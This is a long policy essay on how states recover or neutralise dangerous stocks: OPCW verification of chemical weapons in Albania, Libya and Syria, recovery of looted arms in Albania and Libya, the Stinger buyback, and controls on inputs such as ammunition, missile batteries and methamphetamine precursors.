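
Albania's late declaration seems to have been an honest mistake. The country belonged to the treaty from the day it took effect but reported its stock only in 2003, after officials came across canisters of mustard and other agents in a mountain bunker near Tirana. The old communist government had apparently obtained them from China in the 1970s, and its successors had lost track of them. The state had also lost control of ordinary weapons in 1997, when looters emptied many of its army depots.

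Libya deliberately left filled munitions out of its declaration. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes and joined the treaty in 2004, he declared about 25 tonnes of mustard in bulk containers. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new government reported several hundred shells and a few bombs already filled with mustard. These held far less agent than the containers, but an army could have used them at once.

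In both countries it was the government, and not an inspector, that found the missing weapons.

### Syria's declaration of 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the Convention within weeks. Russia and the United States had pressed it to join, and it wanted to avoid air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Because the country was at war, foreign ships carried the chemicals out of Syria by June 2014, and they were destroyed aboard an American cargo ship and at plants in four countries. Inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and, later, of all 27 declared production facilities.

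An OPCW team compared Syria's declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and kept finding discrepancies. By the end of 2023 Syria had amended the declaration 19 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, five chemical agents and a large number of munitions. Inspectors also found traces of one agent in storage containers at a plant where Syria said it had never been made. Syria did not sufficiently explain the traces when asked. It then refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the full team could not hold another round of talks between April 2021 and October 2023.

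The attacks continued after the last declared chemicals had left the country. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma almost four years later, in April 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so a government that has handed over its nerve agents can still buy it.

The OPCW therefore knew for a decade that Syria's declaration was false. It could say roughly what was missing but not where it was.

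### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors in. By November 2025 the inspectors had visited 19 sites, 15 of them undeclared, and had confirmed that Assad's government deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declarations, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025).

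Progress was slow even with a willing government. The OPCW (2025) explained that the inspected state has to provide safe access, but Syria lacked the money and did not fully control the coast, where inspectors expected to make most of their finds. Unexploded munitions had killed or injured more than 900 people in Syria in less than six months. In October 2025 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council agreed to let Syria destroy weapons where they were found if they were too dangerous to move or store. Inspectors would still have to verify the destruction and preserve evidence of past attacks.

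The first large find came in May 2026. A team discovered dozens of chemical bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of records at several undeclared sites in the coastal and central regions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, so Assad's forces had kept at least some of the types of weapons they used in the war.

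Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information pointing to more than 100 others. Of the 20 or so sites that inspectors had visited before the May find, at least four appeared to be ones Syria should have declared. At that rate, 100 sites would include about 20 that should have been declared, but inspectors did not choose sites at random, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Nineteen of the 26 questions that inspectors had raised about the declaration since 2014 were still open.

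Some of the stock also appears to be being lost. In January 2026 inspectors went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and found them missing. The army opened an investigation. Samples from rotting barrels buried elsewhere contained two chemical warfare agents.

*Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organization had compromised itself long ago. But Syria's own government had opened the sites, and by then had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

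In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions, its foreign minister said in Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). On 9 July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Members had originally wanted every open question settled first, but they changed that rule in November 2025 so they could reward progress. The change was sensible because the new government had inherited the violation and inspectors depended on its help.

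In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had done so for declared chemical weapons inside Syria. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) also reports that in early November they found what they believe to be equipment for making or using such weapons. The announcement of the destruction covered only bombs, so the rockets may not have been destroyed yet.

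The last declared chemical weapons were destroyed in July 2023, but a declared stock existed again within three years.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the treaty that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to any site in the other's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The suspected state cannot refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment, negotiate over what inspectors see, and keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

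No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff can't request one because under the Convention only states can start an investigation, a point the director-general repeated in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A state that makes the request has to accuse another government openly and reveal some of its intelligence. The accused state may respond with a request of its own. Members also have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or for technical help, as Britain did after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

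The worst outcome for the accuser is an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has a hidden stock, and that a visit to the most suspicious site would find it 30 percent of the time. If the inspectors come back empty-handed, the probability of a hidden stock is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

A challenge inspection that finds nothing should hardly change what a careful analyst believes, but it lets the inspected rival say publicly that the OPCW has cleared it. Requesting an inspection is therefore attractive only to a state with very good intelligence about a particular site, and such a state may prefer to use that intelligence privately.

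A challenge inspection would have added little in Syria. The Security Council had already ordered the government to give inspectors immediate access to any site and any person, and Assad's officials obstructed them anyway. The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that effect. The threat can't be very strong after nearly 30 years without a request.

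### Why verification worked where it did

The OPCW dealt with eight owners, all of them governments. A government can order its army to open a bunker, and it can lose votes, trade and reputation if it refuses. New York's register of assault weapons depended on hundreds of thousands of private owners, most of whom apparently did not register because they expected the police would never come.

Military stocks of chemical weapons are also bulky. They need bunkers, guards, special vehicles and people trained to handle leaks, and these leave traces in satellite pictures, budgets and people's memories. Such traces are most useful for finding stocks big enough to fight a war, but smaller ones can be missed. Syria hid dozens of bombs and rockets for more than twelve years, and Albania lost track of 17 tonnes of its own stock.

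Inspectors could live at the destruction plants because there were only 46 plants, and they never all ran at once. The OPCW inspects the chemical industry more sparsely because it has far more sites. About 5,150 factories and laboratories are open to inspection because they make or use chemicals that could serve in weapons, and the OPCW inspected 196 of them in 2023. At that pace, it would take about 26 years to visit each one once. The OPCW concentrates on the riskiest sites. It inspected 11 of the 28 that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but only 3 percent of the largest group.

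Verified destruction requires a state's consent. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have never joined the treaty, so they have declared nothing and inspectors have no right to enter. South Korea's defence ministry estimates that North Korea has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The higher figure equals almost 7 percent of the total that inspectors have verified as destroyed.

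### The knowledge that survived

Destroying a stock of chemical weapons leaves behind people and documents that could help produce another. Some later attackers did not need an old stock. Islamic State made its own sulfur mustard in Iraq, and in 2017 assassins used VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader at an airport in Malaysia.

The best-known case is Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret in the 1970s and 1980s. Russia never declared any. In September 2017 it destroyed the last of its 39,967 declared tonnes of chemical weapons, and in March 2018 somebody put a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England. Skripal and his daughter survived, but a woman exposed to the agent from a discarded bottle died that July. Britain held Russia responsible, which Russia denied.

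The public evidence doesn't settle whether the poison came from an old, undeclared store or from a new batch. If it came from an old store, Russia's declaration under the treaty was incomplete, and better inspections might in principle have revealed this. If it was new, a small laboratory and some experienced chemists were able to make enough for an assassination even after the destruction programme. An army would still need factories and large amounts of ingredients, which governments can watch for.

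In November 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. It was the first change to the list since the Convention took effect, and it came into force in June 2020. Using Novichok was already illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. But members now have to declare any Novichok agents they hold or make, even for research, and open the laboratories to inspection.

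In August 2020, two months after the change, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that his blood contained a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list.

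## Recovering looted arsenals in Albania and Libya

In Albania in 1997 and Libya in 2011, civilians and militias emptied the army's depots, and new governments had to look for the weapons in homes, militia bases and abroad. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, can count a declared stock because a government still holds it in bunkers.

### How Albanians came to hold half a million military weapons

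In the 1990s, after communism fell, companies in Albania offered savers extraordinary returns through pyramid schemes, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones and so needed ever more deposits. The schemes failed in early 1997, and people lost their savings. Many blamed the government, and protests against it grew into an uprising in which police and soldiers abandoned their posts.

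The communist army had stored weapons in warehouses all over the country, so most Albanians lived fairly near a depot. Some looters wanted guns to sell abroad or use in crime, but many took them because everyone else was doing so. An official in Elbasan told researchers from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that he had ended up with a pistol and an AK-47 and his wife with another AK-47, and that they wondered why they needed them all.

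Albania's official count of looted stocks is 549,775 weapons, 839 million rounds of ammunition and 16 million explosive items, according to the government's *Small Arms and Light Weapons, Their Ammunition and Explosives Control Strategy 2019–2024*. That is about one weapon for every six Albanians. Small Arms Survey (2002) published higher figures from the national security adviser's office, which add up to about 643,000 weapons and 1.58 billion rounds. *Ready or Not* (Hvidemose, Istrefi and colleagues, 2009) gives a lower estimate of 524,226 weapons. These totals look more exact than they can be. Steve Brown's *The Munitions Challenge in Albania* reports that some 16 ammunition storage areas were set on fire, and the fires probably destroyed many of the records.

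### What the state got back

The authorities began collecting weapons in March 1997. A law of August 1998 let people surrender looted weapons without prosecution until August 2002, and a second amnesty ran from March 2003 to May 2005. By June 2005 the state had recovered 222,918 weapons, 41 percent of the official total or 35 percent of the security adviser's. It had recovered only 14 percent of the ammunition and 10 percent of the explosives, although people had presumably fired or detonated some of the rest.

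| Period | Weapons recovered | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| March 1997 to September 2001 | 176,864 | about 39,000 |
| October 2001 to June 2005 | 46,054 | about 12,000 |
| January to April 2017 (third amnesty) | 1,603 | |
| 2018 and 2019 | 711 | about 360 |

Almost four-fifths of the weapons recovered by 2005 had come in by September 2001. SEESAC, a clearinghouse for arms control in south-eastern Europe, recorded no voluntary surrenders between 2012 and 2016. Its count of 1,863 weapons by March 2017 is higher than the government's figure for the whole amnesty, so even the recent figures are rough.

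People were much more likely to give up some types of weapon than others. The table uses the security adviser's figures from around 2001. They cover only about 97,000 recovered weapons, far fewer than the ministry's count, so they are more useful for comparing types than for judging the total.

| Type | Looted | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistols | 38,000 | 170 | 0.4% |
| AK-47 rifles | 226,000 | 17,522 | 8% |
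| Ordinary rifles | 351,000 | 66,995 | 19% |
| Mortars | 770 | 242 | 31% |
| Grenade launchers | 2,450 | 792 | 32% |
| Machine guns | 25,000 | 11,643 | 47% |

The state was least successful at recovering the weapons most useful for crime. Pistols are easy to hide, and both frightened shopkeepers and robbers would want them, while households have little use for mortars and nowhere convenient to hide them. Australia's amnesties similarly brought in guns that people had forgotten in the attic.

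The recovery figures also include many guns whose collection made little difference. *'You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door'* (Faltas and Paes, 2003) is the most detailed account of the collection. Local people told Faltas and Paes that up to a third of the guns collected in a UN project in 2002 were damaged or badly corroded. Police in Korca, in the south-east, said they had brought in weapons from other areas to meet a ministry quota.

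Albania did not always destroy the weapons it recovered. Most Albanians disliked destroying public property that might fetch money, and a defence ministry officer said the ministry had handed 150,000 small arms and light weapons to a state-controlled export company. Keeping recovered weapons had already proved dangerous in Mozambique. UN peacekeepers there collected about 190,000 weapons after the civil war ended in 1992 and gave most of them to the new army, which stored them so badly that they were soon back in circulation.

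### An amnesty without a threat behind it

Albanian police went door to door asking people to hand over weapons or sign a statement that they had none. Shkelqim Sina, the weapons adviser to the UN project, worried that some officers preferred to collect signatures, which saved them the trouble of recording and carrying guns.

The first amnesty's deadline, 4 August 2002, clearly sped up collection. In July and the first days of August, the UN project collected 31 percent more weapons than in the previous three months, at more than three times the weekly rate. People expected arrests after the deadline, but a new government took office at the end of July and arrests did not noticeably increase. The new government soon broke up the collection service, and about 250 officials lost their posts. Some police officers had to ask foreign organisations what to do when people still wanted to surrender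 guns.

UN staff, whose project had stalled, then helped draft the second amnesty. Faltas and Paes think this was a mistake, because it showed people who had ignored the first deadline that they had been right to. This case fits well with UN CASA's advice that an amnesty needs a credible threat of prosecution.

### Roads instead of cash

In 1998 the Albanian government asked the UN to help it buy back the looted weapons. A UN mission advised against this because paying for so many guns would be expensive, the cash could cause inflation in a fragile economy, and donors would not want to reward people for breaking the law.

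Expense was not a strong reason to reject cash payments. The police colonel in charge of collection thought $100 a weapon would have worked, or $55 million for the entire official total, and the programmes the UN ran instead cost far more per gun. The colonel's own objection to cash was stronger, because neighbouring countries were full of weapons and a standing offer would have drawn them in. This happened soon afterwards in Sierra Leone, where Small Arms Survey found that a $300 payment attracted additional weapons to the area.

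The UN instead offered public works to whole communities in Gramsh, a poor district of about 55,000 people in central Albania. The project, launched in January 1999, aimed to disarm three of the district's nine communes, according to the United Nations (1999). Organisers first set up district and village committees and ran a publicity campaign. Residents then chose what they wanted, such as a better road, street lighting or telephone lines, and the police received vehicles and radios. Weapons collection began only after these steps, and construction was to follow.

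Nobody had planned for handling the explosives. People threw boxes of ammunition out of third-floor windows and sent children carrying guns to the collection points. On the first day, a NATO bomb disposal officer had to make more than 30 dangerous items safe.

Residents of Gramsh handed in 5,981 weapons and 137 tonnes of ammunition. The organisers had hoped for 10,000 weapons, about the number the district would have held if the looted guns had been spread evenly over the population. On that assumption, the project recovered around 60 percent of them. It cost $1.24 million, or $207 a weapon, and two-thirds of the money went to the public works. A second project, in Elbasan and Dibra, collected 5,700 weapons at $557 each. One village in Dibra got a road although its residents had not surrendered anything, and the only weapons counted there were ones the police had confiscated.

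The third project, in 2002, made communities compete, and only the winners got a prize. If a community of F families handed in W weapons, its score was

W × (W / F)

A village of 100 families that surrendered 50 guns scored 25. A town of 1,000 families needed 159 guns to beat it. Large places still had an advantage, but a smaller one than if the organisers had only counted guns. Many contestants misunderstood the formula. The organisers also counted broken rifles, and in one case spare gun barrels, but used grenades only to break ties. People still surrendered about 49,000 grenades, shells and other explosive items, apparently because they were afraid to keep them at home.

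The three projects together cost $7.8 million and collected about 20,000 weapons, an average of $389 per weapon. Those weapons were only about 9 percent of what Albania had recovered by 2005. The police collected most of the rest without offering prizes such as roads. In 2002 they collected similar amounts in the seven prefectures where the UN offered no prizes. Faltas and Paes plausibly attribute some of this to national publicity for the project, but the prizes themselves still seem to have added little. They were probably worth paying for mainly as aid to poor districts.

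Faltas and Paes argue that collective rewards work only when people don't need their guns, can't sell them for much, and think of them as shared property. They doubt that a poor farmer would give up a gun worth $250, or one he needed to protect his family, because somebody offered to build a school. The last condition was missing in Kosovo, where people owned their guns individually. A 2003 amnesty there that offered communities similar rewards collected 155 of an estimated 317,000 illegal weapons.

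### The weapons that went to Kosovo and Macedonia

Many of Albania's looted weapons had left the country before the UN arrived. Fighting between Serbian forces and ethnic Albanian rebels broke out in neighbouring Kosovo in 1998, and traffickers carried guns over the northern border. People interviewed by UNIDIR estimated that up to 200,000 looted weapons went to Kosovo and Macedonia. About 200,000 more were thought to be still in Albania in 2003, and the state had recovered about 200,000. These rough figures add up to as many as 600,000, slightly more than the official total of 549,775.

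The exports reduced Albania's own problem but armed its neighbours. NATO collected more than 10,000 small arms from the Kosovo rebels in 1999, yet much of their arsenal was believed to be hidden across the border in northern Albania. Weapons held by ethnic Albanian groups helped fuel an insurgency in Macedonia in 2001. NATO collected 3,875 weapons there in a month. Estimates of the rebels' holdings had ranged from 2,500, their own figure, to 85,000, the government's. IWPR's *Armed to the Teeth* traces a sudden rise in the number of guns in Macedonia to the Albanian looting of 1997.

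Criminals still use the weapons that stayed in Albania. In April 2021 police found 18 sites in Tirana where a gang stored and modified military weapons, most of which dated from 1997, according to the Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania’s past*. An Albanian journalist told the organisation that looted guns had probably been used in the vast majority of gangland killings since 1997. The state collected 484 and 702 weapons in the two years covered by its *National Report of Albania on its Implementation of the United Nations Programme* (2022). If 150,000 remained, collecting them at 500 a year would take about 300 years.

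### Libya's missing missiles

When Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi in February 2011, rebels broke into army depots for weapons. NATO began bombing his forces in March. As those forces retreated, they left ammunition stores unguarded across the country, and anyone with a truck could take rifles, machine guns, mortars, rockets and shells.

Foreign governments worried most about shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, because one person can carry one and shoot down an airliner. Andrew Shapiro, the American official in charge of the recovery effort, estimated in *Addressing the Challenge of MANPADS Proliferation* (2012) that Gaddafi had acquired about 20,000 of these missiles over four decades. Most were SA-7s, a Soviet model from the late 1960s that homes in on an aircraft's heat.

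The United States gave $3 million to specialist charities in April 2011 and had promised $40 million by November. It had no army in Libya, so it attached technical experts to teams led by the rebel government. The teams searched more than 1,500 bunkers and, by February 2012, had secured about 5,000 "MANPADS [man-portable air-defence systems] and components".

Neither 5,000 nor 20,000 is the right number for calculating a recovery rate, so the 25 percent they give is unreliable. The 5,000 includes components as well as missiles, and a usable weapon needs a missile in its tube, a launcher grip and a battery, so the teams may have secured fewer than 5,000 usable weapons. The 20,000 includes every missile Gaddafi had ever acquired. His army had used some in training and let others decay, NATO's bombs had buried some, and rebels had fired some at tanks and soldiers, for which they are badly suited.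 If these losses came to 10,000, for illustration, the teams secured up to half of what was left. When Shapiro was asked how many were still missing, he said, "we don't know and probably never will."

The cost per missile is just as uncertain. Dividing $40 million by 5,000 items gives $8,000 each, but the money was also meant to pay for securing other weapons and a national inventory that had barely begun.

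Even a few thousand missing missiles would have been a large addition to the world's uncontrolled stock. Small Arms Survey's *Missing Missiles* cites a 2004 American government estimate that 500,000 to 750,000 such missiles existed and that roughly 1 percent, or 5,000 to 7,500, were outside government control. According to the Arms Control Association, armed groups had shot down at least 25 civilian aircraft with such missiles.

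Missiles are much easier to destroy before a government loses control of them. Between 2003 and early 2012 the United States helped more than 30 countries destroy nearly 33,000, including almost 6,000 in Bosnia. American officials had tried to raise the subject with Gaddafi before the uprising, but he kept his missiles.

### Why the militias kept their weapons

Libya differed from Albania mainly because the people who had looted its depots won the war. Militias from towns such as Misrata and Zintan had captured the depots and regarded the weapons as theirs. The new government depended on these militias for security and put tens of thousands of their members on the public payroll without first disarming them, which gave commanders good reason to keep both their men and their weapons.

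Shapiro expected the militias to hand over many of their missiles as they joined a national army, but they never formed one. A collection day in Benghazi and Tripoli in September 2012 brought in only a few hundred weapons. In 2014 the country split between two rival governments, each with its own militias, and after that no armed group could safely disarm before its rivals did.

Some weapons had left the country by then. East Idaho News' *State Dept* reported that in 2011 American officials saw no "firm evidence" that missiles had crossed the border. But Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi drove home to northern Mali with machine guns and rockets, and in January 2012 they helped start a rebellion. Within months the rebels and their Islamist allies had taken the northern half of the country. In April 2012 Lebanon stopped a ship, the *Letfallah II*, carrying Libyan arms apparently meant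 for Syria's rebels. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo, reported in 2013 that it had found or was investigating transfers to more than 12 countries.

Weapons from Libya let Tuareg rebels in Mali defeat an army that had contained earlier uprisings. The weapons did not create the conflict, since Tuareg groups had rebelled several times before. The flow of weapons out of Libya seems to have slowed after 2014, because renewed civil war made them more valuable inside the country.

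### Buying back Stingers

The United States had tried buying back missiles two decades earlier, in Afghanistan. From 1986 the CIA gave Afghan fighters at least 2,000 Stingers, which are American shoulder-fired missiles, to use against Soviet aircraft. After the Soviet army left in 1989, the CIA wanted the unused ones back so that nobody could fire them at an airliner.

Congress reportedly provided $10 million at first to buy back Stinger missiles, and another $55 million in 1993. Each missile had originally cost the American government about $35,000. Steve Coll writes in *Ghost Wars* (2004) that the CIA ended up paying between $80,000 and $150,000 for each, and that about 600 were still missing in 1996. The $65 million would have bought more than 1,800 missiles at the original price, but at $100,000 each it bought 650 at most, before payments to middlemen.

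The CIA's offer helped to raise the price of the missiles. Once Afghan commanders knew the CIA would pay, they had no reason to accept less from anyone else, and each missile it bought made the rest scarcer. Iran was also trying to buy them, and an owner could wait or ask for a better offer at no risk.

Australia avoided this in 1996 by setting its prices at pre-ban levels and making it a crime to keep the guns afterwards. The CIA had no police in Afghanistan, so it could not threaten people who kept their weapons. In Albania, by contrast, looting had created such a glut that gun prices fell sharply, and a buyer could have paid little.

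The Stinger programme may have been worth the money. Afghans could not make Stingers or import new ones, so the buyback could not draw in more missiles, as payments for rifles drew in more rifles in Sierra Leone. Even $150,000 to remove a working missile is little compared with the cost of losing an airliner. But the sellers were warlords in a civil war who could spend the money on other weapons. Many of the missiles still missing in 1996 probably stopped working within a few years as their batteries aged.

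### Speed, security, trust and price

Albania never recovered most of its looted weapons, and most of those it did recover came in during the first few years. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference between the two countries. American-backed teams in Libya were searching bunkers while the war was still going on, and they secured many missiles. They quickly reached weapons abandoned in depots but could do little about those that militias had already taken.

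Security mattered more. Albania escaped a civil war, and order had largely returned by 2002, when 78 percent of people surveyed in seven prefectures rated their local security as moderate or better. Owners most often gave up a gun because they no longer needed it or a campaign had persuaded them. Those who kept one mostly wanted to protect themselves and their families. Waiting did not help in Libya, because the need for protection grew after 2011.

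Trust in the state seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In Kukes, on the Kosovo border, nobody in the survey rated the police as efficient, yet people there most often said they had surrendered weapons out of fear of the police. Albania's police could still confiscate guns from people's homes, whereas in Libya the militias were stronger than the police.

A high resale price always hinders recovery, because anyone who surrenders a weapon gives up what a smuggler would pay for it. Albanians at first sold their guns to buyers in Kosovo, and when that trade declined, rural people without criminal contacts became more willing to surrender theirs. The collectors could not have planned for this, but it suggests that closing a border to smugglers recovers more weapons than raising the reward.

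Two later collapses are much less well documented. When Afghanistan's army dissolved in August 2021, its inventory included more than 300,000 American-supplied small arms, according to a Pentagon report to Congress. The Taliban took over the state and its depots, so nobody could recover the weapons for the former government. The BBC reported in 2025 that the Taliban had captured about a million weapons of all origins and that roughly half had since been lost, sold or smuggled.

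In Syria, soldiers abandoned their bases in December 2024 as Bashar al-Assad fled, and civilians and armed groups looted the weapons left behind. Israel bombed hundreds of military sites within days, destroying much of the heavy equipment before anyone could take it. The new authorities opened offices where former soldiers could hand in their weapons and receive temporary identity papers. No reliable national total of the small arms looted or recovered seems to exist.

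## Controlling ammunition, batteries and chemical ingredients instead of the stock

A government that can't collect looted weapons or other items can still restrict what those items need to work. Ending CFC production, for example, made old chillers harder to keep running.

Controlling an input works best when existing items are useless without it and it has no substitute. Holders must also be unable to stockpile it, because it spoils or takes up too much room. It helps if only a few suppliers make the input, since officials then have few firms to watch. The input should also have few lawful uses, because any control falls mostly on honest buyers.

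Stored supplies delay the effect of a control. If a holder has K units, uses u a year and can keep them for L years, even a complete cut-off has no effect until K/u or L years have passed, whichever is shorter. The owner of a leaky chiller with no spare refrigerant will need more within a year. Someone with 200 cartridges who fires ten a year can continue for 20 years, provided the cartridges last that long.

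### Ammunition

Most cartridges still fire after several decades if they stay dry, and target shooters routinely use military surplus from the Cold War. Hobbyists also reload spent cases at home. Nobody has a reliable count of the ammunition in American homes, but US manufacturers make roughly 8 billion rounds a year. If 150,000 shootings a year took ten rounds each, criminals would need about one in every 5,000 of those rounds. Making ammunition scarce for everyone would therefore hurt sport shooters long before it disarmed criminals, so a useful control has to target particular buyers.

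California tries to control ammunition through background checks on buyers, which voters approved in 2016 and which began in July 2019. A dealer sends the buyer's details to the state justice department, which looks for criminal convictions and other legal bars to the purchase. At first most buyers paid $1 for a quick check against the state's gun records, and people who weren't in those records paid $19 for a fuller one.

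State data filed in a lawsuit over the checks cover about 345,000 checks run between July and November 2019. The checks stopped 101 people whom the law barred from having ammunition. They also rejected about 62,000 other purchases, or 18 percent, often because a buyer's address or name didn't match an old gun record. In the first half of 2023 the state ran more than half a million checks, rejected about 11 percent of purchases and stopped 141 barred buyers.

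The count of 101 people probably understates the effect. In 2004, before the checks existed, the criminologist George Tita and colleagues examined two months of ammunition sales records in Los Angeles and found that 2.6 percent of the buyers were legally barred. At that rate, about 9,000 of the 345,000 checks in 2019 would have involved a barred buyer. Some of those buyers may be among the 62,000 rejections, and the Los Angeles shops may have been unusual, but many barred people had presumably stopped trying to buy from dealers. They could still ask a friend to buy ammunition for them or use what they already had.

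No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the checks on shootings. Doing so would be hard because the pandemic began eight months after the checks did, and gun violence then rose across the country.

The law's future is also uncertain. A federal judge struck it down in January 2024 for violating the Second Amendment, but an appeals court voted 2–1 to let the checks continue in the meantime, according to JURIST's *US appeals court overrules decision blocking California ammunition background check law* (2024). In July 2025 a panel of three appeals judges ruled against the state. California Insider's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on California’s Background Check to Buy Ammunition* reports that the majority objected to a new check for every purchase, however recent the last one, while the dissenting judge thought the delay and expense too small to matter. The court set that ruling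 aside in December 2025 so that 11 judges could rehear the case. At the March 2026 hearing, they were divided over whether the checks resemble the gun licences that the Supreme Court has accepted, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026). They appear not to have ruled by early December 2026, and the checks remain in force.

In 2007 Switzerland stopped letting militia soldiers keep army ammunition at home. Recovering it was relatively easy because the army had issued the cartridges in sealed tins and knew who had them. By 2011 it had recovered more than 99 percent, but soldiers could still buy cartridges in shops.

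### Missile batteries

Portable anti-aircraft missiles seem better suited to this approach. Each launch needs a disposable battery unit, which sport shooters and farmers have no use for. Governments have also hoped that age would disable the missiles they failed to recover.

Published estimates of the shelf life of the Strela-2M, a version of the Soviet SA-7 that Gaddafi bought in large numbers, range from 10 to 22 years. In *Persistent Perils*, a study of missiles held by armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa, Schroeder (2024) warns against treating these figures as the missile's life span, because shelf life is the storage time that a manufacturer recommends and a missile may work for much longer.

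Evidence on whether old missiles still work is mixed. Syrian rebels said in 2012 that none of the 50 Strela-type missiles they had captured at an army base worked. If those missiles were a random sample of a larger stock, that would suggest that fewer than about 6 percent of the stock worked. But they all came from the same base, and rebels who wanted newer missiles from abroad had some reason to say the old ones were useless. In 2019, by contrast, a bomb disposal expert examined Peruvian missiles made in 1971 and found them fully functional, including the batteries. Experts who tested old Libyan components in 2013 found some still serviceable, and armed groups in Gaza and Iraq have launched missiles of this type since 2020.

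These launches and inspections show that some missiles survive for almost 50 years, but not what share do. Small Arms Survey (2004) had already suggested that 20 years might be a conservative estimate of some components' lifespan, and that lack of training was a more realistic limit on attackers. The Stingers that the CIA never bought back may therefore have stayed dangerous for longer than expected from the age of their batteries.

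The battery is also a weaker constraint because armed groups have replaced factory batteries with improvised ones. Many groups don't depend on old stock. Schroeder found more advanced missiles with armed groups in at least nine countries of the region between 2015 and 2023. Foreign governments, especially Iran, were the main source, and a government willing to supply a missile will also supply its battery.

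### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

Illegal drugs provide the best measurements of what happens when a government suddenly cuts off an input. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors, the chemical ingredients that producers convert into the drug.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared the months before and after the shutdown, mainly with data from California. They tracked the price and purity of drugs bought by undercover agents, hospital and treatment records, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest. They had no unaffected part of the country to compare with, but so many measures changed so sharply just after the shutdown that another cause is unlikely, at least for the first few months.

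| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | fell 50% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | fell 35% | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50% | close to their old level within 18 months |

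Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime. The health benefit was large but brief. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That benefit made closing the two companies worthwhile, but the government could not repeat that particular measure.

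The market recovered because producers found other suppliers and switched to a closely related chemical, which pharmacies sold in cold medicine. The federal government tightened its rules again in 1996 and 1997. In the mid-2000s many states limited sales of the medicine itself, so millions of people with colds had to ask at the counter and show identification.

States adopted the limits at different times, so researchers could compare those that had them with those that did not yet. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. They found no evidence that people used less of the drug, presumably because large producers in Mexico made up the difference. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste.

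When Mexico restricted the same chemicals, large producers switched to a method that did not need them. Methamphetamine sold in the United States is now typically more than 90 percent pure, at least as pure as before the 1995 shutdown. American sentencing rules still punish a given weight of the drug far more heavily if it is at least 80 percent pure. A drug-market expert argued in testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that this distinction no longer makes sense.

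Each control worked, but only until producers found a substitute. A government that relies on controlling inputs should expect to keep extending the list of controlled items.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company that makes the DNA for them. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason to order. If either check raises a concern, a specialist reviews the order before the company ships it.

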